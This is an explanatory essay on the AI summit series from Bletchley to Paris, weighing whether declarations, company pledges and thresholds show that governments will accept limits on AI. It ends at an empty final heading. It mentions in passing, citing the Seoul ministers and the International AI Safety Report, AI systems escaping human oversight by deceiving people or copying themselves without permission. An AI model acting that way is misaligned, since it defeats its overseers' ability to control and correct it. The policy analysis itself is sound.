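# AI summits and the UN red-lines campaign as evidence of whether governments will accept limits on AI

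## The first AI summits and how to read a government's signature

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026, and the United Nations has opened discussions of its own. Much of this diplomacy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many governments have signed a text that treats these models as a possible cause of catastrophe, but a signature is weaker evidence than it looks that a government would accept limits on building or using them.

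### Bletchley, November 2023

The first summit came together quickly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that hawks in Sunak's own party opposed inviting China, while his team thought an agreement without Beijing would mean far less. China sent a delegation, which endorsed the result.

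The UK Government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of 29 names: 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. Other counts differ mostly because only some writers include the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024. "Signatory" is a loose term here, because the list appears under the phrase "The countries represented were", and signing a text of this sort means agreeing to be listed.

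The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration saw the gravest risks in the most advanced AI models. They worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said one reason was that nobody fully understands what the models can do.

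Their commitments to act on it were much weaker. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country, expressly allowing approaches to differ according to national circumstances and law. They also resolved to support a research network, keep talking and meet again.

### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. China signed neither. Its absence from the leaders' declaration means little, because that group was small and also left out India and Brazil. Its absence from the ministers' statement means more, because the signatories were the same as at Bletchley except that China, Brazil and Ireland dropped out and Mexico and New Zealand joined. Ritchie and colleagues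 add that China did not rule out taking part in future, and that it signed the declaration at the next summit, in Paris.

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit went into more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is the capability to give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other is an AI's capability or propensity to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also promised to work on thresholds, the levels at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. But they only "plan to collaborate" with companies and others to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris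 summit. A government could keep this promise without ever adopting a threshold. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* nonetheless presented it as a first step in a push for global standards.

Companies made the firmest promises at Seoul. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK Government, 2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would include thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable, an assessment of how close the company's models come to them, and an explanation of what the company would do on reaching one. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

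That is a promise to stop, which no government had made or imposed in either summit's texts. But each company sets its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether it has crossed it. The commitments give no outsider the authority to rule that it has. The signatories did accept some outside scrutiny. They promised internal and external red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), incentives for third parties to report flaws, and more detailed information for trusted actors such as home governments. But the commitments leave open whether outsiders will check that a company keeps to its framework, since each company is to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in that. The signatories also kept the right to change their approach, provided they gave public reasons.

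Companies have partly followed through. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies when the number of signatories had grown to twenty. Compliance with an earlier promise was worse at first. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

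### Declarations, pledges and treaties

The first two summits produced declarations and company pledges. A declaration is a joint political text that states endorse without taking on legal duties. A company pledge is a voluntary promise by firms and places no duty on any state, even when governments announce it. Neither summit produced a binding agreement, meaning a treaty or other instrument that creates duties under international law.

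The practical difference between a binding agreement and a declaration appears when a government changes its mind. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a state must perform a binding agreement in good faith, whatever its domestic law provides and however its preferences change. If it breaks the agreement and injures another state, it owes reparation, and the injured state may retaliate in proportion. Under a declaration, other states can complain but have no legal claim. Negotiators also build exits into treaties, which narrows the difference. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

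A treaty of this sort for frontier AI exists only as a proposal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched one pair of institutions modeled on nuclear ones. An international agency would monitor how states regulate frontier training, and only states it had certified could import the most advanced chips.

Any of these documents can contain a limit, and the two main forms are red lines and thresholds. A red line prohibits a specific use or behaviour of AI under all circumstances. Use red lines restrict what people may do, such as handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system, while behaviour red lines restrict what a system may do or be able to do, such as copying itself without permission. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a duty or a halt applies. The easiest kind to write down is an amount of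 computation, and EU lawmakers singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. According to Belfield, such numbers are popular because developers and regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, but they know the amount of computation beforehand and can use it as a stand-in.

### Five questions to put to a text

Abbott and colleagues measure how law-like an international arrangement is along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given someone else to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. The three vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki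 Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security, was fairly precise but expressly not binding.

These dimensions describe a text's legal form and leave out what it is about, so a scheme for judging AI diplomacy needs a question about content in front of them and a question about cost behind them:

1. Does the text contain a limit, either a red line or a threshold?
2. How precise is it? "Do not drive faster than 50" is a rule, and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard. Domestic courts can give a standard a definite meaning over time. Where no court exists, the drivers decide for themselves what counts as reckless.
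3. Whom does it oblige, states or companies, and in law or only politically?
4. Who verifies? Verification means checking by someone other than the party that made the promise.
5. What does signing cost?

The idea of a costly signal comes from the study of how states judge each other's intentions. A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it was sincere, because the act requires a sacrifice or carries a risk. Cheap talk, by contrast, is a statement that a government can make just as easily whether or not it means it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by spending money or effort at the outset, as when they mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff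 with either kind, though he found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes seem to.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. It also counts policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways of tying hands, which would make a summit declaration a costly signal. But most summit texts seem too vague to tie a government's hands, because citizens can punish a broken promise only if they can tell it was broken. Whether a declaration is a costly signal therefore depends largely on how precise it is.

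A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 in 100 governments willing to accept limits on AI would sign a vague declaration, and that 90 in 100 unwilling ones would sign it too. A signature then multiplies the odds that a government is willing by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is next to nothing. A refusal multiplies those odds by 5/10, and so halves them. With cheap texts, the refusals carry most of the information. (This assumes that governments refuse because they dislike limits. One might also refuse because it finds the text too weak, so its stated reasons matter.)

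Two findings from political science are reasons not to apply the scheme mechanically. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that even diplomatic statements that are easy to make can change what states believe about each other's intentions. States that come to see another as hostile may arm or switch alliances, so governments have reason to choose their words carefully. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues from the record of the Cold War that states avoid tying their hands even where their security depends on other states believing them. If Reiter is right, a government's preference for flexible wording on AI is ordinary behaviour, and the lack of a treaty is poor evidence that governments are especially hostile to limits on the technology.

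### The scheme applied to Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration sets no limit on AI's uses, capabilities or level of risk. The closest it comes is its signatories' resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and "as appropriate" lets each signatory decide whether to act.

The text is much more precise about the danger than about the response. The signatories affirm, recognise, welcome, encourage and resolve, and almost no domestic policy would clearly contradict any of it. The only sentence with a date is the one in which they look forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did.

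The declaration placed no legal duty on any state. The signatories assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier models, who were not parties to the text. They did not appoint anyone to check what governments did afterwards. The summit did lead to an international scientific report on AI risk, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the report was meant to inform governments. These features put the declaration in the bottom row of the classification by Abbott and colleagues, which is for arrangements that are low on every dimension. Their examples in that row include the Group of Seven and the balance of power.

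Governments could sign the declaration without giving up much. Shortly before the summit, Sunak had said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and nothing in the declaration required him to change that position. Inviting China was arguably harder politically, since it meant overruling part of the governing party. To coincide with the summit, President Biden issued an executive order requiring American developers of models more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The order was better evidence than the declaration of how far the United States would go at that moment.

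### Two readings

A low score at the start does not settle where a process is going. Abbott and colleagues trace how states agreed a vague convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and a precise protocol two years later, and how the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which bound nobody, preceded a covenant that did. They also point to the regulation of whaling, where the degree of legalization has stayed about the same, and to exchange rates, where it fell. (The ozone convention was at least binding from the outset, so its negotiators began a step ahead of Bletchley.)

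On one reading of the record since 2023, governments are becoming less willing to accept limits on AI. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. China did not sign at Seoul, and the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris. If this reading is right, later texts should contain fewer and vaguer limits, and the governments that host the leading developers should be the ones that refuse to sign.

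The other reading is that limits are gaining ground, slowly and from a very low base. Within six months of a general warning, ministers had described particular dangerous capabilities and companies had promised to set thresholds. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credited the series' regular meetings with turning early discussion into firm commitments. The memo's many co-authors include Trager as well as Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote the legalization scheme. It predates the Paris summit and already warned that the series could lose its focus. Later in 2025 a public campaign asked governments to agree on red lines outright. This reading holds only if governments themselves at some point name a limit, let someone else check it, and give something up by doing so.

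## The Paris summit of February 2025: from safety to "action"

France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called this one the AI Action Summit. "Action" meant bringing AI into wider use, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit's statement, which contains no limit on AI and barely mentions danger. This was partly a retreat from positions that governments had taken at Bletchley and Seoul, and partly just a change of subject.

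### A larger meeting, and a pitch to investors

Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and about a hundred side events took place over ten days. CSIS judged that the size made consensus much harder to reach but suited France's aim of attracting investment.

The agenda grew as well. Five working groups prepared the summit, on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been Bletchley's whole subject, now came under trust. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* asked how to "massively develop artificial intelligence technologies and uses" in every country while leaving nobody behind and preserving people's freedoms. President Emmanuel Macron still included trusted AI among the priorities, as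 a continuation of Bletchley and Seoul. His special envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, promised to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality", but did not specify which ideas about AI she considered science fiction.

Ahead of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, mostly for new data centres, according to Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*. The press kit had already promoted France to investors, with figures on its low-carbon electricity (93% of production in 2023) and a planned law to speed up permits for data centres. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a further €200 billion for the EU as a whole. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission was to add €50 billion.

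It is hard to tell how much of this was new or firmly committed. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, a commentary from that week, the analyst Wildeford noted that it was unclear how many years the French money would cover or how it would be spent, while the big American cloud companies were spending about $100 billion a year. For the question of limits, the sums matter mainly because they suggest a motive. A government courting data-centre builders has an obvious reason not to spend the same two days discussing when AI developers should stop.

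### The statement, clause by clause

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the full six-paragraph text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The signatories call AI a major paradigm shift and affirm that each country must own its strategy for the transition. They also stress the need to narrow inequalities and to help developing countries build AI capacity.

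The longest paragraph lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and better coordination of international governance. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to support shared resources such as data and open tools. The signatories welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. They also backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.

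On governance, the signatories stressed the need for "a global reflection" on questions ranging from safety to linguistic diversity, and reaffirmed an earlier commitment to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue at the United Nations. In the next three sentences, on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The statement ends with a list of upcoming conferences.

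The phrase about information integrity contains the statement's only use of the word "risk". The Bletchley Declaration, in the UK Government's text, has it more than a dozen times. Subject by subject, the two texts compare like this:

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Nothing |
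| Loss of control | A named source of substantial risk, which developers should plan to prevent | Nothing |
| Misuse | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Information integrity only |
| Testing | Developers responsible for safety tests and evaluations; governments to build testing tools | Nothing |
| Thresholds | None, though countries might classify risks "where appropriate" | None |
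| Access | Support for developing countries and for closing the digital divide | First of the six priorities, with a platform and incubator |
| Work | A passing mention of employment | Observatories on jobs, training and working conditions |
| Energy | AI as a help with clean energy and climate | AI's own consumption, with an observatory |
| Market concentration | Nothing | Something to avoid |

The words "safe" and "safety" occur six times in the summit statement, in strings of adjectives, in lists and in references to the earlier summits. Apart from damage to information, the signatories name nothing that an unsafe system might do. CSIS slightly overstated the change when it wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents.

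The signatories were not much firmer on the subjects they added. In the press kit, the organisers had called AI's energy use "untenable", citing a forecast that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. They had hoped for commitments to use low-carbon power and for new standards, but the signatories agreed only to share knowledge, promote discussion and welcome the observatory. The public interest initiative is the clearest exception, because it led to a foundation, Current AI, whose initial funding Wildeford put at $400 million. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) names nine founding members of the platform, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria.

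On 7 February the Council of the European Union circulated a draft of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) that was almost identical to the final version, except that one commitment was later weakened. In the draft, the participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text they merely take note of discussions in the forums that deal with AI governance. The group responsible for the mapping had met for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its Indian and French chairs, Singh and Verdier. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The final statement omitted the mapping, although a map of existing rules would have restricted nobody.

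The statement was limited in both scope and legal force. A footnote confines it to civil uses of AI, as at the previous summits, so a red line on AI in nuclear command, for example, was out of scope. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states' delegations voted in advance, on 6 February, to endorse the statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI").

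### Who signed

The number of signatories depends on the date of the list and on who counts as a signatory. The usual figure of 61 is CSIS's count of countries and regional blocs. The Canadian list has 60 names: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 63, of which 61 were countries. Digital Watch's list has 73 entries because it includes United Nations bodies, campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face, and lists Estonia twice.

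The United States and Britain did not sign. Wildeford pointed out that four other parties to the Bletchley Declaration also did not sign: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. The other 23 of the original 29 did. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian list, 36 had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. China, which had not signed at Seoul, signed in Paris.

### The missing thresholds and the company frameworks

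The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for Paris, and some outside advisers wrote recommendations on that assumption. *AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed that the summit establish a shared research agenda and a trusted way for companies and governments to exchange information, so that they could work out thresholds together. CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, suggested that diplomats build consensus on thresholds for computing power and on red lines for AI use. It also warned them against the "trap" of negotiating a single consensus statement, but they went on to negotiate one.

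The statement contains no proposal on thresholds and does not mention that ministers had promised to work on one. Experts continued to discuss thresholds. Britain's AI institute and the AI unit of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought together people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, several safety groups, and the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, their account of the discussion, gives some idea of why the work was going slowly.

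Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have decades of accident data on machines with a single use. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses, so nobody has the data for a comparable figure. Most developers therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a test can detect. A tester can find out whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but estimating the expected harm also requires judging how many people would try to misuse it and how many of them would fail anyway. Participants in Paris reported that developers model this risk in different ways and so arrive at different thresholds.

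Not everyone accepted this excuse, since the nuclear industry had also been new when people began to discuss its thresholds. Participants also noted that developers were converging on the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously. But the session left questions open, including what anybody should do when a model crosses a threshold.

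The companies did somewhat better than the ministers, as many of those that had promised a safety framework by the Paris summit published one. Wildeford welcomed new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and thought that a voluntary commitment now covered every top company investing billions of dollars in AI. Mistral, France's leading developer, had promised a framework at Seoul but had not produced one, and Wildeford was more worried that nobody seemed to care than about the missing framework itself. A voluntary promise works only if someone shames the companies that break it, and the host government was in the best position to do so. According to CSIS, no company presented its framework at the summit, and the companies talked about innovation and launched products instead.

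### What citizens and experts had asked for

The organisers consulted the public before the summit. From mid-September to 4 November 2024, the civic platform Make.org and several French institutions ran an online consultation in which anyone could propose ideas and vote for, against or neutral on others' proposals. The report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes. Analysts grouped similar proposals into broader ideas and classed 15 of these as popular and nine as controversial. A proposal generally needed more than 63% of votes in favour to count towards a popular idea.

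Several of the popular ideas would limit AI. The one with the most support, at 86%, was to monitor AI's expansion and better define its role, including by keeping it under human control. Stronger legal frameworks got 81%. Participants also favoured confining AI to particular uses and sectors, with restrictions in fields such as recruitment and arms. A complete ban was controversial, with 49% agreeing with one proposal to stop using AI and 39% disagreeing. These figures cover only people who chose to take part, and older people were overrepresented. According to the consultation's results page, people aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population.

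Meanwhile The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, consulted more than 200 experts on five continents. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* presents the joint results as five priorities: global governance, shared standards, education, environmental sustainability and AI for public needs. Under shared standards, it lists a public report card on companies' commitments and "clear thresholds for AI oversight". Bouverot thanked the participants and welcomed their call for action, since that was the aim of the summit.

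*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published in support of the September 2025 red-lines campaign, cites this consultation and a civil society poll as evidence that people want "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI". The poll supports that claim much better than the consultation does. The citizens' report does not rank red lines, and the experts' thresholds for oversight would not necessarily prohibit anything.

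The ranking comes from a survey conducted after the summit. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) describes how 61 participants at an official side event on 11 February suggested measures, which the organisers condensed into ten. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 civil society organisations ranked the ten, with first place earning ten points, second place nine, and so on. Legally binding red lines against certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems came first, with an average of 7.25. Mandatory independent audits, with penalties for companies that break their safety commitments, came second at 6.52. Holding regular AI Action Summits came last at 3.16.

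Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. It was also made up of think tanks, research institutes and advocacy groups working on AI governance, and The Future Society, which ran the survey with a French partner, later co-organised the red-lines campaign. Together, the two exercises suggest that members of the public who took part wanted supervision and some restrictions on use, while professional advocates wanted binding prohibitions.

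Governments took up the parts of this advice that restrict nobody. Observatories on work, a public interest foundation and a leaderboard comparing the energy use of AI models all appeared at or around the summit, but the report card and the thresholds did not.

### The critics and the organisers' case

The *International AI Safety Report*, published a week before the summit, was the most awkward document for the organisers. Around a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it. The work had begun at the Bletchley summit and had the support of about 30 countries, including France. The report found emerging evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks, and discussed the possibility that humans might permanently lose control of it. The summit gave the report a side event. Wildeford called this dangerously wrong and expected France to regret it. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit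 report*, which is much friendlier to the organisers, described the safety report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". It also records that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) as a verdict on the safety report.

Bengio spent the summit discussing the dangers of frontier models at side events. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, found the statement so vague that it urged countries not to sign. The statement contains nothing close to what the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for in a comment for Jeanmaire and colleagues' survey. He wanted governments to set red lines on both human uses and system behaviours, and to make developers show "with high confidence" that their systems would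 never cross the behavioural ones.

Others were disappointed for nearly opposite reasons. One contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* also thought the summit had missed an opportunity, but to tackle the global inequalities to which AI contributes. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp also asked whether the summit had missed an opportunity, but they were pleased that sustainability had entered international politics and expected it to stay there.

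Much of this disagreement depends on what people expect AI to become. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, credits Bletchley with taking seriously, at least implicitly, that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). If they do, access and electricity are secondary, and the Paris agenda left out the most important issue. If AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, then access to it and its effects on jobs and the climate are sensible subjects for a hundred governments, most of which will never regulate a frontier developer anyway.

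The organisers defended the summit as inclusive. Bouverot called it unprecedented in that respect, and wrote that people across the world wanted a say in the design and governance of AI rather than to be its "passive consumers". The press kit promised a dialogue that included the United States, China, the major emerging countries and every continent. The list of signatories partly supports the claim of inclusiveness, since the 36 newcomers include many countries in Africa, Latin America and eastern Europe that took no part in the first two summits.

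China is a weaker example of the broader agenda's appeal than it looks, because it had already signed at Bletchley, where the agenda was narrow and the subject was catastrophic risk. It evidently did not need a broader agenda to sign, though one may have helped after Seoul. Meanwhile, the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, did not sign. The additional signatures also brought limits no closer by themselves, since the text contained none, although the new signatories did back the UN panel and dialogue, where they would all have a seat. Given the lack of results, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and concentrating on the UN and other existing forums.

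### What was a retreat and what was not

Governments retreated most clearly by letting the work on thresholds lapse. Ministers had set a goal and a deadline, but they missed the deadline and did not record in Paris that the goal was unfinished. The promise was nonbinding and they faced no consequences for breaking it, but it was the closest governments had come in this series of summits to agreeing where a limit should lie.

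The Paris statement's omission of catastrophic harm and loss of control is a milder retreat. Twenty-three parties had warned of these dangers in 2023. Fifteen months later they signed a text that left them out, just after receiving a scientific report that gave them more reason for concern. They did not withdraw the warning, and they commended the summit where they had issued it. Still, a description of the danger would help a government justify a limit later, and the Paris statement contains none. Governments also stopped pressing companies for new promises about severe risks, which they had obtained at Seoul, and only noted the existing ones.

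The Paris summit added access, work, energy and market concentration to the agenda. This changed the subject but did not loosen any limits on AI, and concern about market concentration could even lead to restraints on the largest developers. The new topics did take up some of the leaders' limited time, but nothing at the first two summits suggests that governments were about to agree on red lines before France broadened the discussion.

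Paris also did not weaken any binding rule, since neither earlier summit had produced one. The EU's signatories were already applying binding rules of their own. Pinsent Masons notes that the EU AI Act's first prohibitions on certain practices had taken effect on 2 February, eight days before the summit opened. So the lack of red lines in the Paris text is poor evidence that European governments reject them on principle. But their leaders were becoming less keen on regulation. Von der Leyen promised in Paris to cut red tape, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that the EU gutted a planned law on liability for harm from AI immediately afterwards.

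Scientists continued to work on the dangers. In April, researchers met at a conference in Singapore to agree on priorities for making AI safer, and Davies (2025) reported the results in May in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*. The priorities included research on technical red lines and risk thresholds. Ministers had meant to have proposals on the same subject ready for Paris.

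## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

According to people who followed the negotiations, the United States objected to how much of the Paris statement was about international cooperation, diversity and the environment. Britain's official complaint was that it contained too little on governance and national security. CSIS concluded that the two had refused "for very different reasons", though many people suspected that London had simply followed Washington. The statement contained no limit on AI, so neither government was rejecting one by refusing to sign. Their statements and actions around the summit are better evidence of what limits they would accept.

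### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice president, gave his first foreign address on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), records his four main points. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship. AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them.

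One of his arguments against regulation was that restricting AI now would favour the companies already on top, while the administration wanted to protect startups and graduate students. He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, leaves small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some block European users as a result. He also objected to the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, which he accused of making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He credited America's lead in AI to its open regulatory environment, and expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States.

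These are arguments about privacy law and content moderation, and they don't carry over well to the dangers that governments had named at Bletchley. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would cost a startup nothing. Rules for frontier developers would cost more, but Ritchie and colleagues describe the usual reply, which is that governments could confine such rules to a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. (Critics of that idea worry that it would centralise power, which is closer to Vance's point about incumbents.)

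Vance also said that the United States had every component of the technology, from chip design to applications, and that the administration would make sure the most powerful systems were built there. He wanted partners and international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it. But he had heard that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said "America cannot and will not accept that". He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, takes this as a reference to China and quotes Vance's claim that such partnerships mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

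Admirers and critics interpreted Vance's speech in the same way. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic American commentary, called it a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) described his vision as putting innovation above regulation and international accords.

Vance left without hearing the European leaders reply. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported a widening three-way rift over AI, but the gap on regulation was narrower than Vance's speech suggested. In his closing address, President Macron said that AI needed rules if people were to trust it, but he also supported cutting red tape.

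### The words Washington disliked

The American government did not immediately explain its refusal, according to Reuters, so most of what is known about its objections is second-hand. The best account is a Financial Times report that Unique Tokens republished as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. In it, an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The statement's priorities include "reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance". Other reports concerned specific wording. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best for British people'* (2025) mentions "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable", and CSIS adds the references to diversity and the environment.

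The organisers had some warning. A week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January and said the Trump administration was unlikely to sign a text with so much about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Much of this vocabulary was fairly innocent in context, with "diversity", for example, referring to the AI ecosystem and to languages. But the draft also mentioned gender equality. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data called the refusal unsurprising from an administration whose "version of free speech blacklists these terms". The words stayed in the final text, so the French hosts either misjudged the Americans or cared more about the wording than about an American signature.

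There is some evidence that the refusal to sign was about more than vocabulary. If it had been only about vocabulary, it would be almost no evidence of whether governments will accept limits. In 2026 France held the presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and tried to agree a joint text on technology policy. E&E News' *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech* reports that the United States would not commit to tackling the sector's environmental impact and was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players". The Americans raised these objections even though the text was new and the group was a much smaller one made up of allies. The account comes from French officials, who were on the other side of the argument.

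### London's explanation

The British government agreed with much of the statement, a spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office added that Britain would only sign up to initiatives that were in its national interest, which is true of every government and so does not explain the refusal.

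Vallance (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, and so did Twycross (2025) in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. The question to Lord Vallance had also asked whether the government intended to suggest any amendments to the declaration, but he didn't say. The government had complained of a lack of clarity, and this was an obvious chance to explain what it wanted clarified.

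The complaint fits the text. The Paris statement dropped the concern about cyberattacks and biotechnology raised at Bletchley, and it covered only civil uses of AI. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits. Her colleague Michael Birtwistle told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Both could be right, because the government's official objection was to what the statement left out.

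But others gave different reasons. One person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) quotes the minister responsible for AI as saying there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". Vallance and Twycross identified no passage in their answers that was too vague or too restrictive, though the document could have contained both. It is hard to see what a text about observatories and "global reflection" would have restricted Britain from doing.

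### What Britain signed instead

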